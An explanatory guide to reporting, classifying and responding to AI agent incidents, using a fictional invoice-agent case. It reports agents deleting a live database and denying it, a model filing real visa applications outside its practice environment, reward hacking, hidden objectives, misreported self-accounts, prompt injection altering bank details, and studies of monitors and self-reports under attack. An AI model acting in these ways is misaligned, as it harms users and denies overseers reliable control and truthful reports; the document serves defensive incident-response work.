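A deployer can publish a short disclosure policy. It should list the systems that researchers may test, the methods they may use, and when they can expect a reply. It should also promise not to sue anyone who follows the policy in good faith. The deployer can make that promise only for itself, so it should check what the model supplier's terms allow.

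### A minimal intake form

The same six questions can serve every channel. These are the answers Harlow's bookkeeper might give.

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | We received a payment reminder that nobody at your firm remembers sending |
| When did it happen? | 5 October, mid-morning |
| Is there a run identifier or reference? | I don't know |
| What did you expect instead? | Your office normally rings us first |
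| Is it still going on? | I don't know |
| What harm has it caused, or could it cause? | We might pay an invoice twice |

The form should always offer "I don't know" as an answer. The lack of this option was one of the problems security researchers found when they tried FLARE-AI. The firm can look up the run identifier in the mail server's records, and a user's report button will fill it in automatically. Contact details should be optional, with a note explaining that the firm cannot ask follow-up questions without them. The firm should provide a phone number as well as a form for reporting failures that are still going on.

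The form has no question about the cause because the reporter rarely has the evidence to answer it. A bookkeeper sees the same email whether an agent misread its task, a hidden line in a PDF steered it, or a colleague sent the message and forgot. The cause can also determine which rules apply, since the federal definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, and nobody can tell from an inbox whether that happened. If the form required a cause, some people would guess and misdirect the investigation, while others would give up on reporting.

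FLARE-AI sorts reports with simpler questions. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues included the last question because possessing or submitting such material can be illegal. The form therefore directs the reporter to the proper authorities before they submit anything.

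### Reports from the agent itself

An agent's output could reveal a bad tool call before any person notices it. The simplest way to find out about a failure is to ask the agent what it did, but its answer may be false. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that reportedly deleted a live company database and then denied it when the user asked.

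Models' answers to general questions about their own behaviour are no more reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their behaviour with what they did and found a correlation of only +0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them to choose between two situations raised the correlation to +0.22, but asking about AI assistants in general still gave +0.16. The answers apparently reflected assistants in general more than the particular model.

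An agent's account of a finished run can state the facts correctly but draw the wrong conclusion. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents worked on machine-learning tasks that contained planted shortcuts to a better score. Two judges agreed that 681 runs involved reward hacking, or gaming the score. In 291 of these (42.7%), the agent's text identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. A reviewer who searched only for admissions of wrongdoing would have missed these 291 runs. An AI model classified the texts, so the exact share is uncertain.

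Researchers have therefore tried to train models to report more honestly. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model gave a false answer to a school-level question and then acknowledged the error when asked. The researchers then gave the model a hidden objective, such as booking only one airline even when its flights cost far more, and told it to keep the objective secret. After each task, they questioned it. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives revealed with the share of admissions that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. The trained model scored 0.98, while the untrained model scored 0 because it never admitted to a hidden objective.

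The training did not make the model less likely to pursue the hidden objective. The model also admitted to the instructions it had received whether or not it had managed to carry them out. Chaurasia, Tan and Li later reported that, as a side effect of this training, the model makes more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in the training set.

OpenAI trains models to produce a "confession" after the main answer. This second output lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains that training rewards the confession only for honesty, and that an honest confession does not reduce the reward for the main answer. It argues that cheating may be the easiest way to score well on a hard task, but that showing how one cheated is easier than constructing a convincing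 denial.

One test used a judge model that was bad at counting. The model being trained had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of some other length. The judge became worse at spotting these failures as training went on. The model's confessions became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100%, even though the same judge scored them.

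Barak and colleagues report that confessions fail more often when the model is confused than when it has deliberately broken a rule. Confessions are therefore less useful for reporting authoritative hallucinations, many of which probably come from confusion. They also come after the action, and they may omit problems nobody thought to ask about.

Lee and colleagues trained agents to call a reporting tool alongside each step that served a hidden side task, using about 400 pairs of example runs for each model. Across 15 test environments, the share of runs in which an agent completed the side task undetected fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents made almost no false reports on harmless runs. A strong monitor missed 38–46% of the cases that the self-reports caught. When the researchers tried to defeat the self-reports and the monitor, neither was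 fully robust alone, and using both worked best.

These results come from specially trained models, mostly with misbehaviour the researchers had set up. A deployer can give an ordinary agent a reporting tool and a few closing questions, but has no reason to expect the same accuracy. Text injected into the agent's context could also influence its report, as it can any other output. The security executive writing in TechRadar is right to treat the agent's account as a claim rather than evidence. If the agent reports a problem, someone should compare the report with the trace and the receiving system's records. An agent's report that nothing went wrong should never be enough to close someone else's complaint.

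### What aviation does to get candid reports

Confession training tries to remove the penalty for admitting a mistake, as American aviation has done for people since the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to a body that could not punish them, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the FAA.

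1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report of something unsafe, which may be their own mistake.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter for more detail.
3. NASA returns a dated slip as proof of the report, removes names and other identifying details, and adds the account to a public database. It also sends out alerts about urgent hazards.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record one. But it will not fine or suspend a reporter who meets certain conditions.

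To qualify for the protection, the reporter must have committed the violation inadvertently, reported it within ten days of committing it or becoming aware of it, and had no FAA finding of violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names included. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using all other reports for enforcement.

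A company can easily adopt a written rule that it will not discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake. The rule can exclude people who deliberately bypass controls or try to hide what happened. Staff can then tell whether the rule protects them before they report.

Independence is harder to achieve. A firm can send reports to someone outside the team that runs the agent, or hire an outside ombudsman, but both depend on the firm for their pay. A trade body that collected reports from many deployers would come closer to NASA's independence.

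De-identification works less well in a small firm. If only one employee uses the invoice agent, removing her name from the report will not hide who sent it. Removing the run identifier would also prevent investigators from finding the trace. Confidentiality is more practical. One person keeps the reporter's name during the investigation and removes it before the findings are circulated.

The firm's promise does not bind courts or regulators, whereas the FAA could limit its own powers. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what failed and when the company knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety engineer. GovAI recommends that policymakers pilot safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly.

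Agents also change who risks blame when a mistake is reported. A pilot who reports a mistake is usually describing their own flying, whereas an agent's mistake puts at risk the people who wrote its instructions, granted its permissions or approved its call. The approval log records who approved the action, so that employee is the easiest to blame, even if her screen showed only "Send email?" If the firm disciplines her, her colleagues will learn not to report failures. CoSAI recommends blameless post-mortems, in which the team examines how the failure became possible without looking for someone to punish.

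Some staff also have legal protection. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive prohibits retaliation and requires companies with at least 50 workers to run a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself. An agent can fail badly without breaking any of these laws, so a company's own policy should also protect people who report such failures.

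### Estimating what nobody reported

Even good channels miss some events. A firm with two channels can estimate how many events were missed from how often both channels catch the same event. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose that in one quarter users report 40 events and monitors report 50, and that 10 events appear in both lists. The firm knows of 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 separate events. The monitors caught 10 of the 40 events that users reported, or 25%. If they also caught 25% of all events, then their 50 reports are a quarter of the total:

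`N = 40 × 50 / 10 = 200`

That suggests 120 events went unreported. The estimate depends heavily on the small overlap. With 7 shared events the total would be about 286, and with 13 it would be about 154. If staff sometimes fail to recognise that two reports describe the same event, the overlap will look too small and the estimate will be too high.

The formula assumes that the channels are independent, so that an event reported by users is as likely as any other to trigger a monitor. This is often false. Users and monitors both tend to notice a deleted table, for example, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The overlap also increases if users file reports after seeing the monitor's alert, so the firm should record which channels found each event independently.

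If there were also 300 false statements that no user doubted and no monitor could detect, the counts would still be 40, 50 and 10, and the formula would still give 200, but the true total would be 500. The method can therefore badly underestimate authoritative hallucinations.

The formula overestimates the total when the channels tend to catch different types of failure. If users mostly report wrong answers and monitors mostly catch blocked calls, few events will appear in both lists. With an overlap of only 2, the formula would give 1,000. Estimating each type of failure separately reduces this problem but leaves fewer events in each calculation.

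A firm can check part of the estimate by staging harmless failures in a test copy of the system. If the monitors catch 5 out of 20, that agrees with the 25% in the example. This check is limited because staff can stage only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

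## Classifying a report and setting its severity

After Harlow's bookkeeper reports the strange email, someone at the invoice firm has to decide what kind of case it is and how quickly to deal with it. A form with only one box for the category makes this needlessly hard, because the reviewer knows some things about the case and can only guess at others.

### Five fields instead of one label

Suppose the form offers "unexpected tool call", "hallucination" and "prompt injection", and the reviewer has found that the agent changed Harlow's bank details after reading a PDF. "Unexpected tool call" describes what the agent did, which anyone can check in the trace. "Prompt injection" explains why the agent did it, which takes further evidence to establish. Both labels may apply to the same event, so a reviewer who has to pick one will either leave out a fact or record a guess as fact.

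Giving each report only one label also distorts the statistics. Suppose a firm has 20 unexpected tool calls in a quarter, and investigators later attribute 8 of them to injected text. If they relabel those 8, the count of unexpected tool calls drops to 12, although all 20 happened.

Five separate fields avoid this.

| Field | What goes in it | Example entries |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What somebody saw or can check in a record | Sent an email without a request; gave a false account of its own actions |
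| Suspected cause | The best current explanation, or "unknown" | Injected text; misread instruction |
| Consequence | Harm done, harm narrowly avoided, and controls broken | Customer paid twice; no harm found |
| Confidence | How well the evidence supports each entry, and what that evidence is | Confirmed from the mail server's log; possible |
| Status | What the firm has done and what remains | Agent suspended; other runs unchecked |

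The observation and cause fields should accept several entries, each with its own confidence level. For example, the trace may confirm the change to the bank details while the suspected cause is still only possible. A single confidence level for the whole case would understate the firm's confidence in the change or overstate its confidence in the cause.

Injected text can also appear in the observation field. A reviewer can see a hidden instruction in a PDF whether or not the agent followed it, so its presence is an observation, while the claim that it steered the agent is a suspected cause. If the agent ignored the instruction, the firm still has a malicious document to record, but no unexpected tool call.

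An authoritative hallucination is also an observation, but the reviewer has to check the statement against the trace or the source before calling it false. Explaining why the agent made the statement, and choosing a detailed category of cause, can wait for the investigation.

### What the published schemes classify

Participants at NIST's May workshop discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Several lists of terms already exist, but they were made for different purposes.

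CoSAI's document classifies incidents in two ways. Its summary sorts them into performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias incidents, and misuse. Its main text uses five domains (data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction), based on the attack vector and the area affected. Some types describe what somebody observed, such as "unexpected/harmful outputs", and others describe how an attacker caused it, such as "indirect prompt injection", so one event can fit both types. The types are useful for choosing a playbook, but the summary's list has no type for an agent that takes an action nobody requested.

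Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) separates security failures, which cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those, such as hallucinations, that already occurred in other AI systems. Microsoft based the taxonomy on attacks its own testers had carried out, reviews by teams across the company, and interviews with outside practitioners. The taxonomy helps designers anticipate failures, but whether a type of failure is unique to agents makes little difference to someone handling a complaint about it.

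In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven failure modes after a year of testing deployed agents. One is goal hijacking, in which hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal. Microsoft added it because the original list had not clearly distinguished how an attacker compromises an agent from what the attacker wants it to do. This is much the same problem as mixing causes with observations. Another addition, session context contamination, covers data that an attacker plants early in a session to bias later steps. Each step may look normal on its own, so the observation field should also accept a pattern across a whole run.

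The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) links the entries to real events, such as EchoLeak for "Agent Goal Hijack". The ten names, which Giskard (2025) reproduces, also include "Memory & Context Poisoning", "Cascading Failures" and "Rogue Agents", but none refers to false statements. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. This label combines one observation with three possible causes. That works for a list of risks to guard against, but a case file with only this label would not show which cause the firm suspected.

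Cemri and colleagues based the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025, on 200 traces, or records of actual runs, from seven open-source frameworks in which several agents work together. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The researchers worked with six expert annotators and used grounded theory, which derives categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. They identified 14 failure modes in three categories: system specification and design, coordination between agents, and checking the result or ending the task.

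MAST defines a failure as a run in which the system does not achieve the task's objectives. An agent that finds every unpaid invoice but also changes a customer's bank details has arguably succeeded by that definition. A deployer can use MAST to find out why a team of agents keeps producing bad work, but needs another method to catch harmful side effects.

Later work with MAST also shows how much information can be lost by allowing only one label. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used an AI model to apply the taxonomy to conversations between agents, allowing several labels for each. Before the new training, 88.2% of conversations had a specification or design failure, 67.8% a coordination failure, and 58.8% a checking or termination failure. These figures add up to 214.8%, so the average conversation had failures in just over two of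 the three categories. A form that accepted only one category would have lost more than half of these findings.

The change to Harlow's bank details would end up in a different place under each scheme.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where the change would go |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Security incidents, by attack vector and area affected | Indirect prompt injection, if someone suspects the PDF |
| Microsoft | Ways an agent system can fail | A security failure, through prompt injection from outside content |
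| OWASP | Risks to guard against | Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, or both |
| MAST | Reasons a team of agents fails at its task | Possibly nowhere, if the agents also completed the task |

A deployer can store a label from any of these schemes as an extra tag, along with the scheme's version, to compare its cases with other people's. The five fields should remain the main record because the reviewer can fill them in without first determining the cause.

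### Control incidents and the "uninstructed" test

Under the federal definition, a control incident is a significant, uninstructed action that compromises a limit the operator set, explicitly or implicitly. National Law Review explains that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. A reviewer therefore has to establish what caused the action as well as what happened. A control near-miss requires only a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

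An event can meet the test whether or not it causes harm. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer considers this close to the kind of control incident the guidance describes, because the model left the practice environment for a live government process without being instructed to.

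The word "implicitly" matters in the Harlow case. The agent's permissions allowed it to change bank details, and nobody had told it not to, but the request to draft a reminder implied a narrower task. If the agent made the change of its own accord, the event could be a control incident. Under the firm's own definition, it is so far only a near-miss, because the agent stayed within its permissions and no refund has gone to the wrong account. The case file should therefore record which definition was used to choose the category.

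If the PDF told the agent to make the change, the change counts as instructed, and the event may be a cybersecurity incident but is not primarily a control incident. The same applies to actions caused by a backdoor that someone planted in the model. Hoefer defends the distinction by arguing that an outsider making a system misbehave is very different from an agent crossing a boundary unprompted, even if the headlines look alike. This is a good reason for a developer to make the distinction, because a model that is easy to deceive needs a different fix from one that departs from its task without being deceived.

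The distinction is less helpful to everyone else. The security executive writing in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot and points out that, for the affected organisation, the event is an intrusion. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, objects in a sponsored article summarised by the news site Lebanon24 that investigators usually don't know the agent's intent at the time of an incident. They have only an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions.

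Both critics have a commercial interest, but their practical objection is hard to answer. The federal category depends on the suspected cause, which is usually the least certain entry in the file. A deployer's record of the consequence should include whether the agent broke a control, whatever the cause. The deployer should treat "control incident" as a provisional label. Some cases will also have mixed causes. If the hidden line contained only an instruction to change the bank details, and the agent also deleted the email that contained the PDF, an attacker instructed the change but perhaps not the deletion.

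### A severity scale that can handle near-misses

CoSAI suggests sorting cases by severity, "blast radius" (how much an event can affect), regulatory exposure and the impact on customers or patients. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or have a large blast radius. Reversibility and blast radius are also useful for setting severity after an incident.

The scale below gives each of five factors a score from 0 to 3 and adds them up.

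| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | None found | Inconvenience or small cost | Serious loss | Injury, or a loss that threatens a livelihood or the business |
| Potential harm | None likely | As above | As above | As above |
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | Fully reversible with some work | Partly reversible | Irreversible |
| Reach | One person or record | Several | Many, in one organisation | Many, across organisations |
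| Continuing | Stopped and checked | Stopped but unchecked | May be continuing | Continuing |

Potential harm means the worst reasonably foreseeable outcome, and it cannot be lower than the actual harm. For a near-miss, the reviewer scores reversibility and reach for the outcome that nearly happened. Totals of 0 to 4 are low severity, 5 to 8 medium, and 9 to 15 high.

In one event at the invoice firm, the agent sends a customer the same reminder twice, and an apology settles the matter. In another, the agent tries to delete the whole invoice table, and the call fails only because the database happens to be offline. The latest backup is a week old, and other copies of the agent have the same permissions.

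| Factor | Duplicate reminder | Failed deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 1 | 0 |
| Potential harm | 1 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 |
| Reach | 0 | 2 |
| Continuing | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 (low) | 9 (high) |

The firm should deal with the failed deletion before the duplicate reminder, even though only the reminder caused harm. If the database had been online, the deletion would have scored 3 for actual harm and 12 in total.

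This near-miss is so serious because only luck prevented the harm. If a permission rule had refused the deletion, as the firm intended, the foreseeable harm would have been much smaller. The reviewer should give credit for a safeguard only if it was meant to stop that kind of action and the firm can expect it to work again.

To estimate potential harm, the reviewer also needs to know what else the agent could have accessed. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes an agent's exposure as every credential, tool and programming interface it can access, which may be far more than it used in one run. An incident can also have a wide reach before anyone has measured the damage. Amazon Q, a coding assistant that attackers compromised in 2025, had more than 950,000 installations, according to Cycode.

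Adding scores can understate a serious harm when several other scores are low. If an agent gave one patient the wrong dose, the patient recovered after treatment, and staff had stopped the agent and checked it, the total would be 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7, which falls in the medium band. That rating is too low for an injured patient, so any case with an actual harm score of 3 should count as high regardless of its total.

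Severity scoring also needs a rule for missing information. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, the public demonstration of the US government's older scoring system for cybersecurity incidents, also builds a score from separate factors. It counts unanswered questions as 0 and includes a note that the score is inaccurate until the user has answered them all. During an incident, people could easily mistake a zero entered because nobody has looked for a finding of no harm. It is safer to enter the lowest and highest plausible values and act on the higher total until someone finds out more.

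US-CERT advises organisations to adapt the options and values to their own needs. The numbers above also need adapting, since a hospital and an invoice firm will differ on what counts as a serious loss. A deployer can test its version by scoring a dozen past cases and checking whether the scores rank them in the order it would want to handle them. Legal duties belong in a separate field, because a case with a low score may still have to go to a regulator.

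### Whether two reviewers would agree

If two reviewers would give the same report different severity ratings, its place in the queue depends on who reviews it. A firm can check for this by having two people independently rate the same 100 reports as low, medium or high.

Suppose they agree on 80. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. If one reviewer rated 50 reports low, 30 medium and 20 high, and the other rated 60, 20 and 20, then random ratings in the same proportions would agree this often:

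`0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40`

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers achieved:

`kappa = (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67`

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between low and high the same as one between low and medium, so weighted kappa, which penalises larger gaps more, is often better for severity bands.

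The correction for chance makes the most difference with rare categories. Suppose each reviewer marks 5 of the 100 reports as suspected injections, but only 2 reports are marked by both. They agree on those 2 and on the 92 that neither marked, which is 94% agreement. Chance alone would give 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.37. The reviewers disagreed on 6 of the 8 reports that at least one of them marked, which is easy to miss if only the 94% is reported.

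For MAST, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88. That is high, but 15 traces are few for 14 failure modes, and a busy support desk is unlikely to match that level of agreement. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly grounded the information they shared, and reached only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters. Typical failures included agents stating counts without confirming them. The low score shows that expertise alone does not guarantee agreement, but the two studies used different tasks and labels, so the gap between their scores does not show that one scheme is better.

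Broader categories tend to be easier to apply. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators' agreement, measured by Jaccard similarity, was 0.82 on broad categories and 0.73 on detailed ones. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels two people both chose divided by the number that either chose, and it doesn't correct for chance. The researchers also had people describe errors without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of its detailed labels. A deployer can run the same test on its own reports before finalizing its list of categories, since the list is incomplete if many descriptions don't fit any of them.

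An AI model can suggest labels, and in that study its labels matched the final human labels fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. *MAESTRO* (2026) found less consistency when several AI judges attributed failures to detailed causes. The judges saw the system's final answer and the correct answer, which seldom reveal why a run went wrong. *MAESTRO* also found that about 75% of failures were plausible-looking but unusable responses that raised no error. Software that assigns severity from error messages alone would therefore leave many bad answers without a severity rating.

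When two reviewers disagree, they should compare their reasons and rewrite the definition that caused the disagreement. Reviewers can also agree on the wrong label for a case, for example when both believe an agent's false summary.

### Classifying the Replit deletion

In July 2025, a Replit agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze and then denied it. A code freeze is a period in which a team makes no changes to its live system. Cycode lists the deletion among the incidents behind the OWASP Top 10.

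"Data loss" would leave out the denial, and "hallucination" would leave out the database. An early case file with separate fields could hold both.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | (1) The agent deleted a live database during a freeze: unexpected tool call. (2) It denied having done so: authoritative hallucination |
| Suspected cause | Deletion: unknown, although the agent evidently had access that allowed it. Denial: unknown |
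| Consequence | Loss of live data until someone restores it; a broken freeze; a user with false information during the response |
| Confidence | Deletion: confirmed if the database's own log agrees. Denial: confirmed if the saved conversation contradicts that log. Causes: none yet |
| Status | Open. Remove the agent's access, attempt a restore, check other runs |

On the scale above, a reviewer might begin with 2 for actual harm, 3 for potential harm, 2 for reach and 2 for behaviour that may be continuing. Reversibility could be anything from 1 to 3 until someone tries a restore, and the agent's own account of the backups should not decide the score. The total therefore lies between 10 and 12. The case is high anywhere in that range, so nobody has to settle the reversibility score before responding.

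The deletion appears to fit the later federal definition of a control incident, since the freeze limited what anyone should change. It would no longer fit that definition if investigators found that injected text had directed the deletion, but the observation and the consequence would not change.

### How the record changes

The Harlow case illustrates the process, starting with the first phone call. Suppose the firm updates the file after reading the trace, and again after checking the PDF and the bank's records.

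| Field | After the call | After reading the trace | After checking the PDF and the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Harlow received an unexplained email | The agent sent the email instead of drafting it, and changed Harlow's bank details | As before, and a hidden line in the PDF contains the new account number |
| Suspected cause | Unknown | Email: unknown. Bank details: injected text | Unchanged |
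| Confidence in the cause | None | Bank details: possible | Bank details: likely |
| Consequence | A confused customer | A refund could go to the wrong account | No refund had gone out |
| Severity | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
| Status | Open | Agent suspended, other runs unchecked | Details restored, other runs checked, email still unexplained |

The severity rises when the trace shows a more serious problem than Harlow reported, then falls when the firm finds that it affected only one customer. The file should keep both the highest score and the current one, or a later reader may wonder why the firm suspended an agent over a case rated medium.

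The hidden line contained a request for new bank details but no instruction to send email. If the reviewer had labelled the whole case "prompt injection" and closed it after removing the PDF, the agent might have kept sending drafts to customers. With separate entries, the one for the email stays open until someone explains why it was sent.

Each change to a report's classification or severity should add a dated entry with the name of the person who made it and the evidence they used, and leave the old entry in place. Some legal deadlines run from the moment an organisation becomes aware of an incident, and a file with only the final classification cannot establish when that was.

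## Handling an unexpected tool call

From the trace of the Harlow run, the invoice firm knows that the agent sent an email instead of drafting one and changed the customer's bank details. Nobody expected either call, but they went wrong in different ways, which affects what the firm should check next and which other runs it should worry about.

### Five types of unexpected call

| Type | Example | What in the trace reveals it |
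|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Asked for a draft, the agent calls the tool that sends mail | The tool's name does not match the request, although a suitable tool was available |
| Right tool, wrong arguments | The agent sends Harlow's reminder to another customer | The arguments differ from the request or from an earlier result |
| Repeated call | The agent issues the same refund twice | Two calls have the same tool and arguments, often with an error or a missing result in between |
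| Call outside the task | Asked for a reminder, the agent changes bank details | The permission check reads "allowed", but nothing in the request or the standing rules calls for the action |
| Call outside permissions | The agent tries to open the payroll table | The harness refused the call, or ran it under a rule or credential that should not have covered it |

The text the model wrote just before the call can help show whether it chose the wrong tool. If it wrote that it would save a draft and then called the sending tool, it may have confused two tools with similar descriptions. If it wrote that it would send the reminder, it chose the right tool for something nobody had asked for, so the call was outside the task.

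When a tool call has a wrong argument, the reviewer should search backwards through the run for where the value first appeared. For example, a wrong email address that belongs to the next customer in a list suggests a mix-up, while one that appears nowhere earlier in the run suggests that the model made it up.

Either the model or the harness can cause repeated calls. One request from the model followed by two executions means the harness retried by itself, while two requests mean the repeat came from the model. Retrying after a timeout is risky. For example, a bank may have issued a refund even though its reply never arrived, so a retry could issue a second one. Many repeated calls are harmless, such as reading the same invoice again.

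Calls outside the task are the hardest to spot because the permission log looks normal. The reviewer has to work out which part of the task, if any, the call served. Agents often need steps that nobody mentioned, such as looking up an address before writing to a customer, so a call without an explicit instruction may still be part of the task.

A call that completes outside the agent's permissions is more serious than a refused call, which shows that a control worked. Either the control failed or the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, as happened at PocketOS. Other agents may be able to do the same.

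Injected text could lead to any of the five, and one call can fit more than one type.

### The first steps, in order

1. Stop further actions. The harness should refuse new calls from the agent and from any agents it started, and someone should cancel jobs it has scheduled. This comes first because an agent can make dozens of calls while people discuss what to do.
2. Preserve the trace and memory before restarting anything. A restart can erase temporary files and the list of waiting tasks, and the next run may overwrite the agent's notes. If one of those notes caused the problem, a restarted agent will also read it again.
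3. Revoke the credentials the agent used. Stopping the agent does not stop a script it left on another machine, or another program with the same key. The list should include any credentials the agent found for itself. Changing a password may leave existing sessions open, so someone has to end those too.
4. List every system the agent touched. The trace is the starting point, but responders should also check the receiving systems' own logs, and any system that copies data from them. Harlow's altered bank details might already have reached the payment software.
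5. Reverse what the firm can reverse. This has to wait for the list, because restoring the details in one system is pointless if another system then overwrites them with the wrong ones.
6. Look for the same pattern in similar agents. Other copies may have the same instructions, permissions and documents.

If the team cannot confirm that the agent has stopped, it should revoke credentials before preserving evidence. Otherwise, it can copy the memory first, which takes little time and saves anything that would disappear when the session ends.

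Revoking a credential can itself cause an outage. For example, the nightly backup may use the same key as the invoice agent. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) observes that the accounts and keys AI systems create never appear in the inventories responders use. If one is compromised, the team cannot tell what it could reach or which part of the business depends on it. Saul, who heads the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers respond to security incidents, recommends a list that gives each credential's human owner, its permissions, the business function it supports and a tested procedure for revoking it.

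A person or an ordinary script should carry out the reversals, since the agent has just made a wrong change. Before restoring Harlow's old bank details, someone should save the altered ones as evidence and check that Harlow has not sent genuine new details in the meantime. Some actions cannot be reversed. If the agent sent an email, the firm can only send a correction.

### When to let a step finish

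The harness can safely refuse an agent's next call in most cases, but sometimes one call needs to follow another. Suppose an agent pays suppliers with one call that sends the money and another that marks the invoice as paid. If someone stops the agent between the two, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the next run may pay it again. Unless the payment itself is the problem, it is better to let the agent mark the invoice as paid and then stop it before it starts on the next invoice.

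An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases can cause similar trouble. Some records may be in both databases and others in neither, and this may take staff longer to fix than a completed move would have.

Ending the agent's process does not cancel a request that another system has already accepted. If a bank has accepted a payment request, for example, it will still make the payment, and the firm will lose only the confirmation. The case file should show the result of that call as unknown until someone checks with the bank. Retrying the call before then could cause a second bad payment.

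If an agent is deleting records one at a time, every second adds to the loss, so somebody should stop it immediately, even if this leaves a mess. In general, the responder has to weigh the harm the rest of the step could do against the work of repairing a half-finished one. When nobody can judge this quickly, stopping is usually safer, because an agent that keeps running can do anything its permissions allow.

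This comparison is much easier to make before an incident. Saul warns that customers who improvise can do more damage than the attacker, for example by shutting down an agent and corrupting data that other systems rely on. He advises them to draw up a decision tree for each component that lists the ways to contain it, what each would cost the business, and who has the authority to accept that cost. Saul is writing as a practitioner, and his slides give no figures on how often a shutdown makes things worse.

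Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as writing that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". Deployers can keep that ability without using it every time. Pausing an agent is often better than shutting it down, since a pause blocks new calls while keeping the agent's working state for investigators. A deployer could let anyone on duty pause an agent, and require the system's owner to approve a full shutdown or a restart.

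Good tool design makes it safer to stop an agent at any point. Many databases can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If a payment tool gives each payment a unique reference and the bank ignores requests with a reference it has already seen, a retry won't pay twice.

### How many alerts are real

Responders can take these steps only if they notice the bad call among all the normal ones. Suppose a firm's agents make 20,000 calls a day, of which 10 are bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

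`real alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9`

`false alerts = 19,990 × 0.01 ≈ 200`

`share of alerts that are real = 9 / 209 ≈ 4%`

A reviewer would have to read about 23 alerts to find one bad call. At three minutes each, the day's alerts would take more than ten hours to review. Harmless calls outnumber bad ones 1,999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless calls produces far more false alerts than real ones.

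Catching more of the bad calls would barely improve the share of alerts that are real.

| Monitor | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |

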